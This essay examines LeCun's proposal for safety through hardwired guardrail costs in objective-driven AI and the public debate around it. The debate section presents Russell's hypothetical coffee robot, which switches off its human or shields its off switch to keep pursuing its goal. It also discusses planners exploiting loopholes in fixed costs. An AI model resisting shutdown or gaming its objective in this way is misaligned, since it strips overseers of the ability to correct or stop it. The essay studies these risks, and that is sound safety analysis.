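# Objective-driven AI with hardwired guardrail costs as a safety proposal

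## The proposal and the ideas needed to follow it

Objective-driven AI is a design for artificial intelligence that the computer scientist Yann LeCun set out in 2022. Such a system predicts the outcome of each available plan, gives each outcome a number called a cost, and carries out the plan with the lowest cost. The safety claim is that if the system only minimizes a cost, whoever designs the cost decides how the system behaves, so designers can make it safe by adding terms that are high for any plan that would hurt someone or break a rule. LeCun calls these terms guardrails. Designers write them and fix them in place, and later training does not alter them.

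LeCun said in a 2023 TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*, that a system with hardwired objectives "by construction, cannot produce an output that does not abide by the guardrails". He later told Newsweek, in a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, that with his company's models, "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". But he also told TIME that AI safety is "a complicated engineering problem that we haven't even begun to solve", because nobody yet had a good design for a superintelligent system. His claim is therefore about what a certain kind of machine would do if someone built it. In a WIRED interview that AIPressRoom reposted, he called built-in drives the only way to make AI controllable and safe, but added that "we don't have any demonstration of it".

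### LeCun and AMI Labs

LeCun built the convolutional neural network, a design for recognizing images, in the late 1980s. It still runs in phone cameras and medical scanners, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). In 2018 he shared the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are both much more worried about AI's dangers than he is. He spent twelve years at Meta, five as founding director of its research laboratory FAIR and seven as chief AI scientist, according to Introl's *World Models Race 2026*. In November 2025 he told Mark Zuckerberg that he was leaving. He remains a professor at New York University.

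LeCun's new company is Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, in Paris. He had already used the name for his research programme at Meta. He is executive chairman, and the chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the health-technology firm Nabla. Fortune (2025) put the original fundraising target at €500 million. By March 2026 the company had raised $1.03 billion, about twice that, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office were among the investors. They were betting on what such systems might be able to do, so their investment is not evidence either way on safety. The company does advertise safety, though. Its website promises agents that "plan action sequences to accomplish a task, subject to safety guardrails", and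 names industrial process control, robotics and healthcare among the intended uses.

There is no product to examine yet. Begeek's *World models* (2026) found that none of the companies in this field, including AMI, had said what they intend to sell. Michael Rabbat, who runs AMI's work on world models, told a conference in September that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article.

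AMI does have papers, and the clearest case is *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which in October presented a system for planning in stages. Its top level makes a coarse plan over a long stretch of time, and each level below fills in a shorter stretch. When a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze, three levels of planning raised the success rate from 18% to 73%. The team also compared plans with video recordings of real robots, but did not run the plans on a robot. All five authors list AMI as an affiliation. *AMI + JEPA* (2026), a French Tech Journal newsletter that follows the company, notes that most earlier papers by AMI's staff still had ties to former employers.

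The same newsletter counts a second October paper as AMI's, *RoboJEPA* by Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), though they give their affiliation as Meta. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on data from twelve kinds of robot and used it to make real robot arms grasp, lift and move objects. LeCun and his colleague Randall Balestriero also posted a study on 29 October. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, reports their claim that a small model trained on good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size.

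These results are about prediction and reaching goals. In the planning formulas from Zhang and colleagues and from Zholus and colleagues, a plan's score depends only on how close the predicted states come to the goal, or to subgoals on the way there, and neither formula has a guardrail term.

### A robot carrying tea

Suppose a household robot has to bring a hot cup of tea from the kitchen to a table by the sofa, and a toddler is playing on the rug in between.

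The robot needs a world model, a learned component that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. Engineers train it on recordings of events, often video. By feeding each prediction back into the model, the robot can work through a whole route before it moves. LeCun treats this ability to predict as a precondition for any kind of safety. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that he asked an audience in Seoul in October 2026 how anyone can make sure a system will act safely if it cannot predict the consequences of its own actions.

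Next comes the cost, a number that scores a state or a plan, lower being better. Part of it is the task cost, which measures distance from the goal the user has set. Say the robot counts one point for every degree by which the tea arrives cooler than its owner asked. Another part is the guardrail cost, a fixed part that the designers wrote and that is high for states they judged unsafe. Say they charge 20 points for any route that brings hot liquid within a metre of a person. With three routes to choose from, the sums might come out like this:

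| Route | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the rug, past the toddler | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Behind the sofa | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Out through the garden and back in | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The planner is the procedure that searches for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost. Here it picks the route behind the sofa, which is the desired result.

If a laundry basket blocks the way behind the sofa, the remaining route with the lowest total is across the rug, at 22 points against 30 for the garden, so the robot carries hot tea past the toddler. This is not a malfunction. The guardrail in this example is a soft penalty, which is a safety term added to the cost that a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh. A hard constraint is a condition that every accepted plan must meet, whatever the gain from breaking it. If a hard constraint replaced the 20-point penalty, the robot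 would go through the garden, or stay in the kitchen if the garden door were locked.

LeCun describes guardrails in some places as a soft penalty and in others as a hard constraint. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) defines them as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety" and has the planner minimize them together with the task objective. Read literally, that is a soft penalty. In the TIME interview, he says that the system "cannot" break a guardrail, which describes a hard constraint, as does the phrase "subject to" on the company's website. Only a hard constraint could justify the word "cannot", and even then the guarantee would cover only the robot's predictions about the room, not what actually happens there.

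A planner predicts only a limited way ahead. If the robot sets the cup down at the edge of the table, no guardrail cost arises in the next few seconds, but the toddler may pull the cup over an hour later. The critic is a trained component that estimates the cost a state will lead to later, and after enough experience with spilled cups it should estimate a high cost for that state. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the 2022 design, in which the critic works alongside a second module, the intrinsic cost, which holds all the untrainable cost terms, including built-in drives. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost.

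A hardwired module is one that people write and training does not change. A learned module gets its behaviour from data, so nobody has written down what it will do, and it can fail in situations unlike the ones it learned from. LeCun's 2022 paper requires the intrinsic cost to be hardwired, "immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)", and the stated reason is to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. The critique *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes this requirement.

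Hardwiring a guardrail protects the rule from being rewritten, but the rule's inputs still come from learned parts. The robot uses its trained perception and world model to judge whether a person is within a metre of the cup. If these mistake the toddler for a cushion, the guardrail doesn't add the 20-point penalty and the robot walks straight past.

### The contrast with language models

The leading AI systems of late 2026 work differently. They are language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by predicting what should come next. Developers first train such a model on an enormous amount of text. Then they fine-tune it, or train it further, for instance on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it tends to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Whatever the model has learned about safety is stored in the same parameters as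 its knowledge of grammar and chemistry. Developers cannot look up a safety rule in a separate module, and the model does not score its possible answers against a fixed cost before giving one.

LeCun is drawing this contrast when he says that AI should be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a February 2025 talk in Paris, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he added that language models get their safety from fine-tuning. Such training makes bad outputs rarer but doesn't rule them out, and users keep finding jailbreaks, inputs that make a model do what its safety training was meant to prevent.

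He also has a more mathematical objection. On the Harvard slides, LeCun supposes that each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls quickly as n grows. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1%. He concluded that language models "are doomed" and that nobody could make them reliably factual or non-toxic. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors occur independently and at a constant rate, and that the model can never recover from one, for example by correcting it a few lines later.

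Other parts of that lecture are also out of date. Its slides list "reasoning, planning, math" among the things language models are bad at. By October 2026 LeCun was telling an audience in Seoul that the same approach excels at coding and mathematics. His complaint was now about the physical world, where, as Nam quotes him, there are still no robots that can do what a ten-year-old can. The safety argument relies only on the point that language models' good behaviour is a tendency acquired in training, whereas a planner's would come from a cost that people can read, so it does not require language models to be weak. Even this contrast is only partial, because the planner's perception, world model and critic are also trained, and LeCun's design requires only that training not change the intrinsic cost.

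In late 2026, people and companies use language models rather than objective-driven planners. Language models power everyday chatbots, and *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) describes investors committing trillions of dollars to leading developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Cyprus Mail (2026) reports that Meta, LeCun's former employer, has pushed further into language models. The comparison is uneven because language models have a long public record of failures, while objective-driven AI has hardly any record, good or bad. Evidence about objective-driven AI therefore has to come from related methods. The closest is model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans over a short horizon, carries out the first action and then plans again. LeCun calls his planning scheme identical to MPC, and engineers have used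 MPC to run industrial plants for decades, mostly with models they wrote themselves.

### Three questions

The safety claim depends on the answers to three questions, and the robot with the tea already raises all of them.

It is unclear whether anyone can write down the right cost, since a rule about hot liquid near people doesn't cover a kitchen knife, a wet floor or a cat. LeCun told TIME that designing guardrails is less difficult than people have made it out to be, because it is somewhat like designing laws for people.

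The cost may not hold when a strong planner optimizes against it. The search returns whichever plan scores lowest, even one the designers never pictured, and a better search finds more of these plans. Examples include passing the toddler at a distance of 101 centimetres, or taking the one route on which the world model wrongly predicts that the child will crawl away in time.

A separate module does not by itself ensure that people can control the system. The designers can find the line that sets the value at one metre, but if it should be two, someone has to stop the robot to change it. Stopping would keep the robot from delivering the tea, and nothing in its cost, as written, favours allowing the change.

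## How the architecture is meant to make behaviour safe

The fullest account of the design is LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper that reports no experiments. LeCun writes there that other people had already proposed almost all of its ideas, and that his contribution is a way to fit them together. The paper is mainly about how a machine could learn and plan, and it mentions safety guardrails only in passing. A separate guardrail cost appears about a year later, in the slides for a talk that LeCun gave at MIT in July 2023. He was still presenting the same scheme in September 2025, in the seminar slides *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025). The full safety argument is spread across the paper and the slides.

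### The six modules

Perception turns signals from cameras and other sensors into an estimate of the current state of the world. The world model predicts later states. The cost module, which consists of the intrinsic cost and the critic, scores a state. The actor proposes actions and sends the chosen ones to the motors. A short-term memory stores states with their costs, and the configurator adjusts the other modules for the current task.

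LeCun wants each state the world model predicts to be an abstract summary of a scene rather than a picture, because nobody can predict every pixel of a video. He calls such a model a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Training pushes it to keep what it can predict and drop the rest, so the tea robot's summary of the living room might record where the toddler is but not the pattern of the rug. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he compares this with the gas law, which predicts pressure without the position of any molecule being known.

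The summary matters for safety because a cost can only score what the summary contains. If training left the liquid's temperature out of the summary, no rule about hot liquid could work. The 2022 paper describes a partial remedy in which engineers attach small networks and train them to recover chosen facts from the summary. This pushes the whole model to keep those facts.

LeCun also assumes that every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how much a small change to each action in a plan would raise or lower the total cost. The planner can use this information, called a gradient, to improve the plan instead of trying plans at random.

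### A planning episode

The machine has two ways of acting, which LeCun models on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, instinctive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. In Mode-1 it acts directly from a trained policy, a network that turns a state into an action. In Mode-2 it first plans with the world model and the cost. The guardrails do their work in Mode-2, which LeCun divides into seven steps. For the tea robot they would go like this:

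1. **Perception.** The robot turns its camera images into a state, s[0]. The cost module computes the cost of that state and stores it.
2. **Action proposal.** The actor proposes a first sequence of actions, a[0] to a[T], perhaps a straight line to the table.
3. **Simulation.** The world model predicts the states that would follow, one after another: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. **Evaluation.** The cost module scores every predicted state and adds up the scores. The cost of the plan is F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]).
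5. **Planning.** The actor looks for a sequence with a lower total. This usually means going through steps 2 to 5 many times.
6. **Acting.** The actor sends only the first action, or the first few, to the motors. Then the robot looks again and starts a new episode.
7. **Memory.** The robot stores the states and their costs, which later serve to train the critic.

Step 6 makes this a form of model predictive control. The robot never commits to the whole route, so if the toddler moves, the next episode uses the toddler's new position.

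The paper says the design differs from classical control because the world model and the cost function are both learned. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, instead call the cost function "known" and contrast this with reinforcement learning, in which a system discovers an action's cost by trying it. Each description fits part of the cost module, since people write the intrinsic cost and training produces the critic. Avoiding trial and error is an advantage of the design, because a robot that can compute the cost of spilling tea on a child doesn't have to learn it by spilling some.

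LeCun warns that step 5, the search for the best actions, "may be very difficult in practice", particularly where the cost changes abruptly. The guardrail in the tea example creates such a change because it adds a flat 20 points inside one metre and nothing outside. A small change to the route usually leaves that penalty the same, so its gradient doesn't show which way to turn. Designers could make the penalty rise smoothly as the cup gets closer to a person, or use a search method that needs no gradients. The paper lists several, including the tree search used in game-playing programs.

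### What the cost contains

LeCun writes the cost of a state s as the sum of its two parts, the intrinsic cost IC and the trainable critic TC:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Each part is in turn a weighted sum of smaller terms:

IC(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s)

TC(s) = Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

Each ICᵢ is a fixed function that represents one drive, and its weight uᵢ sets how much that drive counts. For a robot, "pain" would be a high cost when something presses too hard on its body, "hunger" a high cost when its battery runs low, and "instinctive fears" a high cost near dangerous heat, chemicals or electricity. A walking robot could have a term that rewards standing up. A curiosity term would lower the cost of new situations, so that the world model gets varied data to learn from. LeCun also suggests social drives: seeking human company, finding praise rewarding, and finding people's pain unpleasant, which he likens to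 empathy.

Most of these drives protect the robot or help it learn. Few concern harm to others, though the empathy term does, and perhaps so does a suggestion that cost should be high when the agent wields dangerous tools. Meta AI's preview of the design four months earlier also included the "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints", which is closer to what LeCun later called a guardrail. He gives no formula for any of the drives. A formula for empathy would need a way to infer pain from the state that perception and the world model supply.

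LeCun argues for governing behaviour through a cost by comparing four methods. Engineers can program a behaviour directly, write an objective that the behaviour would satisfy, train the system to copy an expert, or have it infer an objective from what experts do. He prefers a written objective to direct programming because it takes less work and copes better with surprises. A robot programmed to "go behind the sofa" is stuck when a laundry basket blocks the way, while a robot with a cost can look for another route. This flexibility also carries a risk, since the alternative route in the tea example led past the toddler.

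The critic covers what happens after the planner's horizon. During planning, the memory stores each state with the time τ and the intrinsic cost at that time. To train the critic, the system retrieves an old state and the intrinsic cost that arose some interval δ later, then adjusts the critic to shrink the squared difference between that cost and the critic's estimate:

loss = ‖IC(s at time τ + δ) − TC(s at time τ)‖²

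Suppose the critic estimated a cost of 1 for the cup left at the edge of the table, and the later spill had an intrinsic cost of 9. The loss is (9 − 1)² = 64, and training raises the estimate for cups near edges. LeCun calls this the simplest version and mentions others that predict a series of later costs. The stored states can also be ones the world model only predicted. The critic could then learn about spills without any spill taking place, but what it learned would be only as accurate as the world model's predictions.

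Dawid and LeCun compare changes in the trainable critic to the influence of culture, norms and other people. In this comparison, the fixed intrinsic cost holds basic needs, and the critic holds what the machine learns about acceptable conduct, which training can change.

### The guardrail cost in the slides

In the 2022 paper, the configurator sets the user's goal by adjusting the cost module, chiefly the critic, and the goal has no separate cost. In the MIT slides, LeCun draws separate boxes for the task objective and the guardrail objective. Another slide in the set keeps the older division between unchangeable intrinsic costs and a configurable critic that "implements subgoals". The two schemes are compatible if the guardrails belong to the intrinsic cost and the task belongs mostly to the critic, but LeCun does not say this explicitly.

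The slides also specify that guardrail costs apply to the entire predicted trajectory. In the diagram of a two-action plan there are two guardrail boxes and one task box. LeCun prints no formula, but with G for the guardrail cost, u for its weight and "task" for the distance between the final state and the goal, the diagram amounts to this:

plan cost = task(s[T]) + u × (G(s[1]) + G(s[2]) + … + G(s[T]))

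Every state must be scored because harm often happens before the final one. A route that does harm by crossing the rug still ends with the tea safely on the table, so a guardrail that scored only the final state would not penalise it.

LeCun applied the same idea to chatbots. In the design he showed at MIT, the system plans an answer as a series of abstract summaries, and a task cost and several guardrail costs score them for factuality, toxicity and style. A trained language model then turns the finished plan into words. He wrote that minimizing the costs "gives guarantees" and that such a system would need no fine-tuning on human ratings. But the costs score the plan, so a guarantee about it would not automatically cover the sentences a user reads.

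The claim became stronger over the following months. In his closing slides at MIT in July 2023, LeCun wrote that guardrail objectives "can make them safe". By January 2024, at the University of Washington, he had added the words "by construction", and he kept them at Harvard in March. The guardrail diagrams are the same in all three sets of slides, so the new wording did not reflect a new mechanism. In the Washington lecture he also compared safe AI to safe turbojets, which have few good designs and endless bad ones, and expected "years (decades?) of careful engineering". Taken together, the two statements mean that "by construction" describes a finished machine, after engineers have found the right costs by trial and error.

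LeCun's talks do not settle whether a guardrail is a soft penalty or a hard constraint. At MIT he wrote that guardrail modules "implement constraints", yet the planner in his diagrams minimizes them along with the task objective. In his 2025 seminar slides, he adapts the planning diagram to physics experiments and replaces the guardrail objective with constraints "that the trajectory must satisfy", but on the adjacent safety slide the guardrail is still one of the objectives to minimize.

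### What the weight decides

If guardrail costs are added to the task cost, their effect depends on their weight, u. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot has two plans. Plan A passes close to a person and has a task cost of 2 and a guardrail cost of 10. Plan B goes round the person and has a task cost of 5 and a guardrail cost of 0. The total cost is 2 + 10u for A and 5 for B.

| Guardrail weight u | Total for plan A | Total for plan B | Plan with the lower cost |
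|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 5 | A, close to the person |
| 0.3 | 5 | 5 | neither |
| 1 | 12 | 5 | B, round the person |

The planner takes A whenever 2 + 10u is below 5, so the guardrail holds only if u exceeds 0.3. That threshold is the extra task cost of the safe plan, 3, divided by the guardrail cost of the unsafe one, 10, so it changes with the situation. If someone shuts a door and the longer way round raises the safe plan's task cost to 14, the threshold rises to 1.2. With a weight of 1, which was ample before, the planner now sends the robot past the person.

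Because the guardrail cost is summed over time, rushing past someone counts as safer than walking past slowly, unless another term penalizes speed. Suppose plan A's 10 points come from five moments near the person at 2 points each. If the robot hurries and spends only two moments there, the guardrail cost falls to 4 and the threshold rises to 0.75.

A designer can address all this by choosing a very large weight, which LeCun's equations allow. The documents contain no rule for choosing the weight and no numerical example.

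### Uncertain outcomes and long plans

So far each plan has had one predicted outcome. LeCun handles uncertainty with latent variables, numbers that stand for what the machine does not know, such as whether the person will stay seated. Each setting of these variables gives the plan a different predicted outcome. According to the slides, the system can then plan for the worst case or the average case.

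Whether the planner minimizes the average cost or the worst-case cost can change which plan it picks. For example, with a guardrail weight of 1, the person might stay seated in nine out of ten of plan A's predicted futures. In those nine, the guardrail cost is 0 and the total is 2. In the tenth, the person gets up into the robot's path, the guardrail cost is 10 and the total is 12. Plan A's average is 3, lower than plan B's 5, so a planner that minimizes the average picks plan A, and the robot walks past the person. A planner that minimizes the worst case compares 12 with 5 and picks plan B, and the robot goes round. The 2022 paper describes an option between these two, which is to minimize a combination of the cost's average and variance, so that plans with widely varying outcomes are rated worse.

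Worst-case planning takes a lot of computing, though it seems a natural choice for a guardrail. If each latent variable has k possible values, there are kᵗ possible futures after t steps, or 59,049 for three values and ten steps. LeCun says that the system must therefore search selectively and prune. It can only find the worst case among the futures it examines, and it can only examine futures the world model can produce. LeCun lists too little training data for the world model among the reasons for uncertainty. If the training data contained no toddlers, the model might not predict that one could suddenly crawl towards the cup.

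Long tasks also require planning at more than one level, because nobody plans a journey as a series of muscle movements. LeCun's example in the slides is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The upper level of the planner minimizes the distance to Paris, and the first step of its plan is to get to the airport. That step becomes the goal of the lower level, which minimizes the distance to the airport by going down to the street and taking a taxi. An "action" at the upper level is therefore a condition for the lower level to meet. LeCun puts guardrails at both levels and writes that they "ensure safety at every level".

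Different levels would need different guardrails, since the upper levels work with coarser summaries. A plan at the level of "cross the living room" may leave out where a toddler is sitting, so that only a guardrail at the lower level can take the child into account. The lower level might then find no safe way across. LeCun recommends going back and forth between the levels until their plans fit together, so the upper level could switch to a route through the garden. In his 2022 paper, he calls planning in levels "a largely unsolved problem". Zhang and colleagues have made some progress on it with a simulated robot in a maze, though without guardrails.

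### Weights, Mode-1 and unsolved problems

The terms of the intrinsic cost are immutable, but the configurator can change their weights. It sets uᵢ and vⱼ so that the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times. LeCun warns that if the configurator could reshape the intrinsic cost too freely, people might lose control of the machine's built-in drives, including its safety guardrails. He suggests letting the configurator change only the weights of the intrinsic terms and limiting more elaborate adjustments to the critic. He sets no minimum for a guardrail's weight. In the two-plan example, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.2 would be enough to switch the robot from plan B to plan A. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it could learn to break a task into subgoals.

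In Mode-1, the policy A turns the current state straight into an action, a[0] = A(s[0]), without using the world model or the cost. The cost module still computes and stores the cost of the current state. LeCun includes this mode because planning is slow and the machine has only one world model, which it can use for one task at a time, whereas several policies can run at once. Training can adjust the policy until its actions come close to a good sequence that the system planned in Mode-2. The MIT slides call this "compiling" Mode-2 into Mode-1. Any influence the guardrails have on a Mode-1 action comes from the earlier plans that the policy learned to copy.

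The lectures of July 2023, January 2024 and March 2024 also list problems to solve, and the same three are relevant here. One is planning with inaccurate world models, where the aim is "preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space". Another is learning cost modules. For this LeCun has in mind inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a cost from observed behaviour by giving low cost to what people actually did. A third is exploration, with curiosity as a built-in objective. LeCun told Manyika that when a system is unsure what an action will do, it should take the action, observe the result and correct its model. The slides do not explain how a planner should weigh curiosity against the need to avoid bad plans in the same uncertain parts of the space.

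## The public debate from 2019 to 2024

LeCun was defending safeguards in a machine's objective three years before he published his design. From 2019 to 2024 he argued about them, mostly in public, with Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Nobody had an objective-driven machine to test, so the arguments can't settle who is right, but they show fairly precisely where the two sides disagree. Both sides expect designers to get some objectives wrong. LeCun thinks engineers will find these mistakes the way they find other faults, by running the machine and fixing what breaks. His critics think engineers might find them too late if the machine is powerful enough.

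### The coffee robot

In 2019 LeCun posted on Facebook a short essay, written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, arguing that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, reproduces the thread that followed. A commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that an AI told to make money on the stock market would resist being shut down, because shutdown would interfere with its goal. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, then reduced the objection to a very small decision problem.

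The problem is a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions, chance decides some of the outcomes, and the agent looks for the actions with the highest expected reward. Russell set it up like this:

1. The robot gets a reward for fetching the coffee and for nothing else.
2. The model also contains a "human", who has some probability, however small, of switching the robot off.
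3. The robot has a button that switches the human off.

The best plan for fetching coffee then includes pressing the button, because the robot can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, pressing the button removes that risk, and the reward doesn't penalize pressing it. The robot needs no hatred or survival instinct to choose this plan. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation". Later mathematical work examines how far the result holds outside toy problems.

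LeCun answered with five points, two of which concern the objective. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms, and "rather incompetent" to have no way of adding terms when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would certainly kill people and which nobody would build. He also wrote that the robot's reason to protect itself ends once the coffee has arrived. His other two points concern stopping a system whose objective has already failed. He wrote that any machine is vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to neutralize a rogue one would always win, given similar computing power.

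Russell gave no numbers, but adding some makes the effect of a safeguard term easier to see. In this example, the cost is 1 if the coffee never arrives and 0 if it does, and the human has a 1% chance of switching the robot off. The safeguard adds 5 to the cost if the robot switches off the human. The last row comes from Zador, who suggested in the thread that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch.

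| What the robot does | Expected cost, coffee only | Expected cost with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the human alone | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Switches the human off | 0 | 5 |
| Shields its own off switch | 0 | 0 |

If only the first two actions exist, LeCun is right that a simple term fixes the problem. Russell is also right, because his claim was about an objective without that term. Once the robot can shield its switch, however, adding the term only makes it choose a different bad plan. Zador had offered the force field as a harmless alternative to killing, but Russell replied that he also wanted to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off. The designers could add a term for shielding too, but only if they had thought of it. Richard Mallah, another participant, doubted that anyone could list all the caveats, and expected commercial pressure to put AI on the market before people had tried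 hard enough to list them.

Zador's main objection was that killing people would rarely be the best plan for a real robot, because people would retaliate. That may be true, but as Russell pointed out, it changes the problem he had set. Russell's example proves that a harmful plan can be optimal under an objective that looks harmless, but it doesn't show how often that would happen in a machine with safeguards.

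### Correcting an objective after the fact

The argument then turned to LeCun's second safeguard, the ability to add terms later. Russell said that companies were already building machines with bad objectives, and cited social media feeds that maximize clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximizing clickthroughs several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell answered that this supported his point. He said Facebook had stopped because the objective was wrong, and that it had put this objective into a system that was not very intelligent but was connected to billions of people for hours every day.

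LeCun found the story "unremarkable" because people had noticed bad side effects and corrected them. The case counts against his remark about stupidity, since capable engineers at a leading company deployed an objective they later had to replace, but it supports his view that such mistakes are correctable. However, the coffee robot puzzle concerns a machine that can resist its engineers, which the feed could not do.

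In 2019, LeCun described the ability to change a machine's objective as one of the great advantages machines have over people: "we will be able to directly modify their intrinsic objective function". But his 2022 paper requires an intrinsic cost that is closed to external modification. The two statements are compatible if "external" excludes the designers, but if it includes them, they could not correct a mistake in a guardrail.

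Bengio, who was trying to mediate, raised the possibility of an AI intelligent enough to foil people's attempts to set its objective. LeCun suggested building equally powerful AI to set the objectives, something like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. In such a network, a generator produces outputs such as images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio replied that discriminators and critics tend to be biased, and that a generator optimized against a discriminator that has stopped learning ends up producing a single kind of output. This is a problem for any design in which a strong optimizer works against a fixed evaluator, including one with hardwired guardrails, which are fixed by definition.

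Russell wanted to abandon fixed, known objectives. He preferred machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore leave alone any part of the world whose value is unclear to them. Bengio liked the idea. LeCun listed points he thought everyone might accept: nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be updatable, people must update them whenever bad effects emerge, and there should be an easy way to train minor aspects of them through interaction. He wrote that they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally producing a system with a bad objective that people could not modify and enough power to threaten humanity.

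In his closing comment, Bengio argued that more capable agents find it easier to exploit a gap between their objective and what people meant, and that each gap does more damage. He wrote that this "does not leave much time and warning to react".

### Jet engines

LeCun mentioned in 2019 that early jetliners lost wings, and by 2023 the comparison with aviation was central to his case. In an interview with The Hub, a Canadian outlet, he called AI safety "just another engineering problem" and said that asking how to make human-level AI safe before anyone has invented it is like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. When OpenAI set out to solve alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) within four years, he wrote on Twitter that nobody simply "solves" safety for turbojets, cars or rockets either, and that reliability comes from "continuous & iterative refinement".

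The comparison with jet engines is a good one in several ways. Engineers built the engines, studied the failures and improved the next version, rather than proving them safe from first principles, and passengers now fly without worrying about them. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually enough for the same method to work. In his account, developers start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) where they can turn them off, and make them more capable step by step.

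He made this case on 22 June 2023 at a public Munk Debate in Toronto, where he presented objective-driven AI as the design to refine. According to *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, Video Highlight's automatic summary of the recording, Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, replied that refinement by trial and error may be fine for less powerful technologies but not for something as powerful as superhuman AI. The method works only if people survive a failure, notice it and can act on it. After a jet crashes, investigators can examine the wreckage and the fleet can be grounded, but people could not respond that way to a machine that had disabled its off switch.

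I think this is the strongest reply to the comparison, but it only works if no smaller failures come before the first serious one.

LeCun's gradual path is meant to supply the smaller ones. But suppose the coffee robot starts out too simple to know what its button does. It fetches coffee for a year and passes every test. Then an upgrade to its world model lets it predict the button's effect, and a fault that was always in its objective appears for the first time. The harm depends on how much stronger the upgrade made the robot, so the argument for testing relies heavily on capabilities growing in small steps.

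The proposal also relies on developers stopping when a test goes badly. In spring 2023 LeCun argued on Twitter with Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless people first solve alignment. LeCun cited company law as proof that societies can govern entities more capable than any individual. Yudkowsky doubted that companies are that capable, because it was not clear to him that all of Meta's employees together exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann in every dimension of brilliance. If he is right, we can learn little from companies about controlling an AI smarter than everyone who writes its rules.

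In another post from those weeks, LeCun wrote that, at worst, developers would fail to find a good way to make such systems safe and so would not deploy them. This assumes that developers will recognize an unsafe system before they release it, which is the point in dispute. He gave The Hub the example of nuclear-powered cars, which people considered in the 1950s and abandoned as too dangerous. But people already knew that radiation was dangerous, so they did not have to learn it from the cars' behaviour.

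LeCun was also more confident than his evidence justified. He admitted to The Hub that nobody had yet built the design he was proposing and that he couldn't tell whether it would work, but a few sentences later he said he was not worried because he had a solution. Bengio responded on stage that proposing solutions to the safety problem means "there is a problem that needs to be fixed", as quoted in *Munk Debate on AI*. LeCun could accept that and still call the risk negligible, because his forecast assumed the problem would be fixed. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes is among those who dispute that LeCun's solution would work.

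### The Toronto vote

The motion in Toronto was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records that the opponents won by swinging three percentage points of the vote to their side. Support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards, according to a comment under von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023).

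Even the small swing is doubtful. Von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, reports that the voting system broke down at the end and that the organizers collected the second vote by email, with an unknown number of replies. The 3 percent figure is also a net change, so many more people may have switched in both directions. Munk Debates (2023) misread it when it announced that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions.

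Mitchell and LeCun opposed the motion for different reasons, so a vote against it did not imply support for LeCun's guardrails. Mitchell thought superhuman AI was too remote to take seriously, and she considered it a fallacy to imagine a machine smarter than people that lacked the common sense to understand their requests. LeCun thought human-level AI was achievable and that engineers would have to build the safety in.

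### Loopholes in a fixed rule

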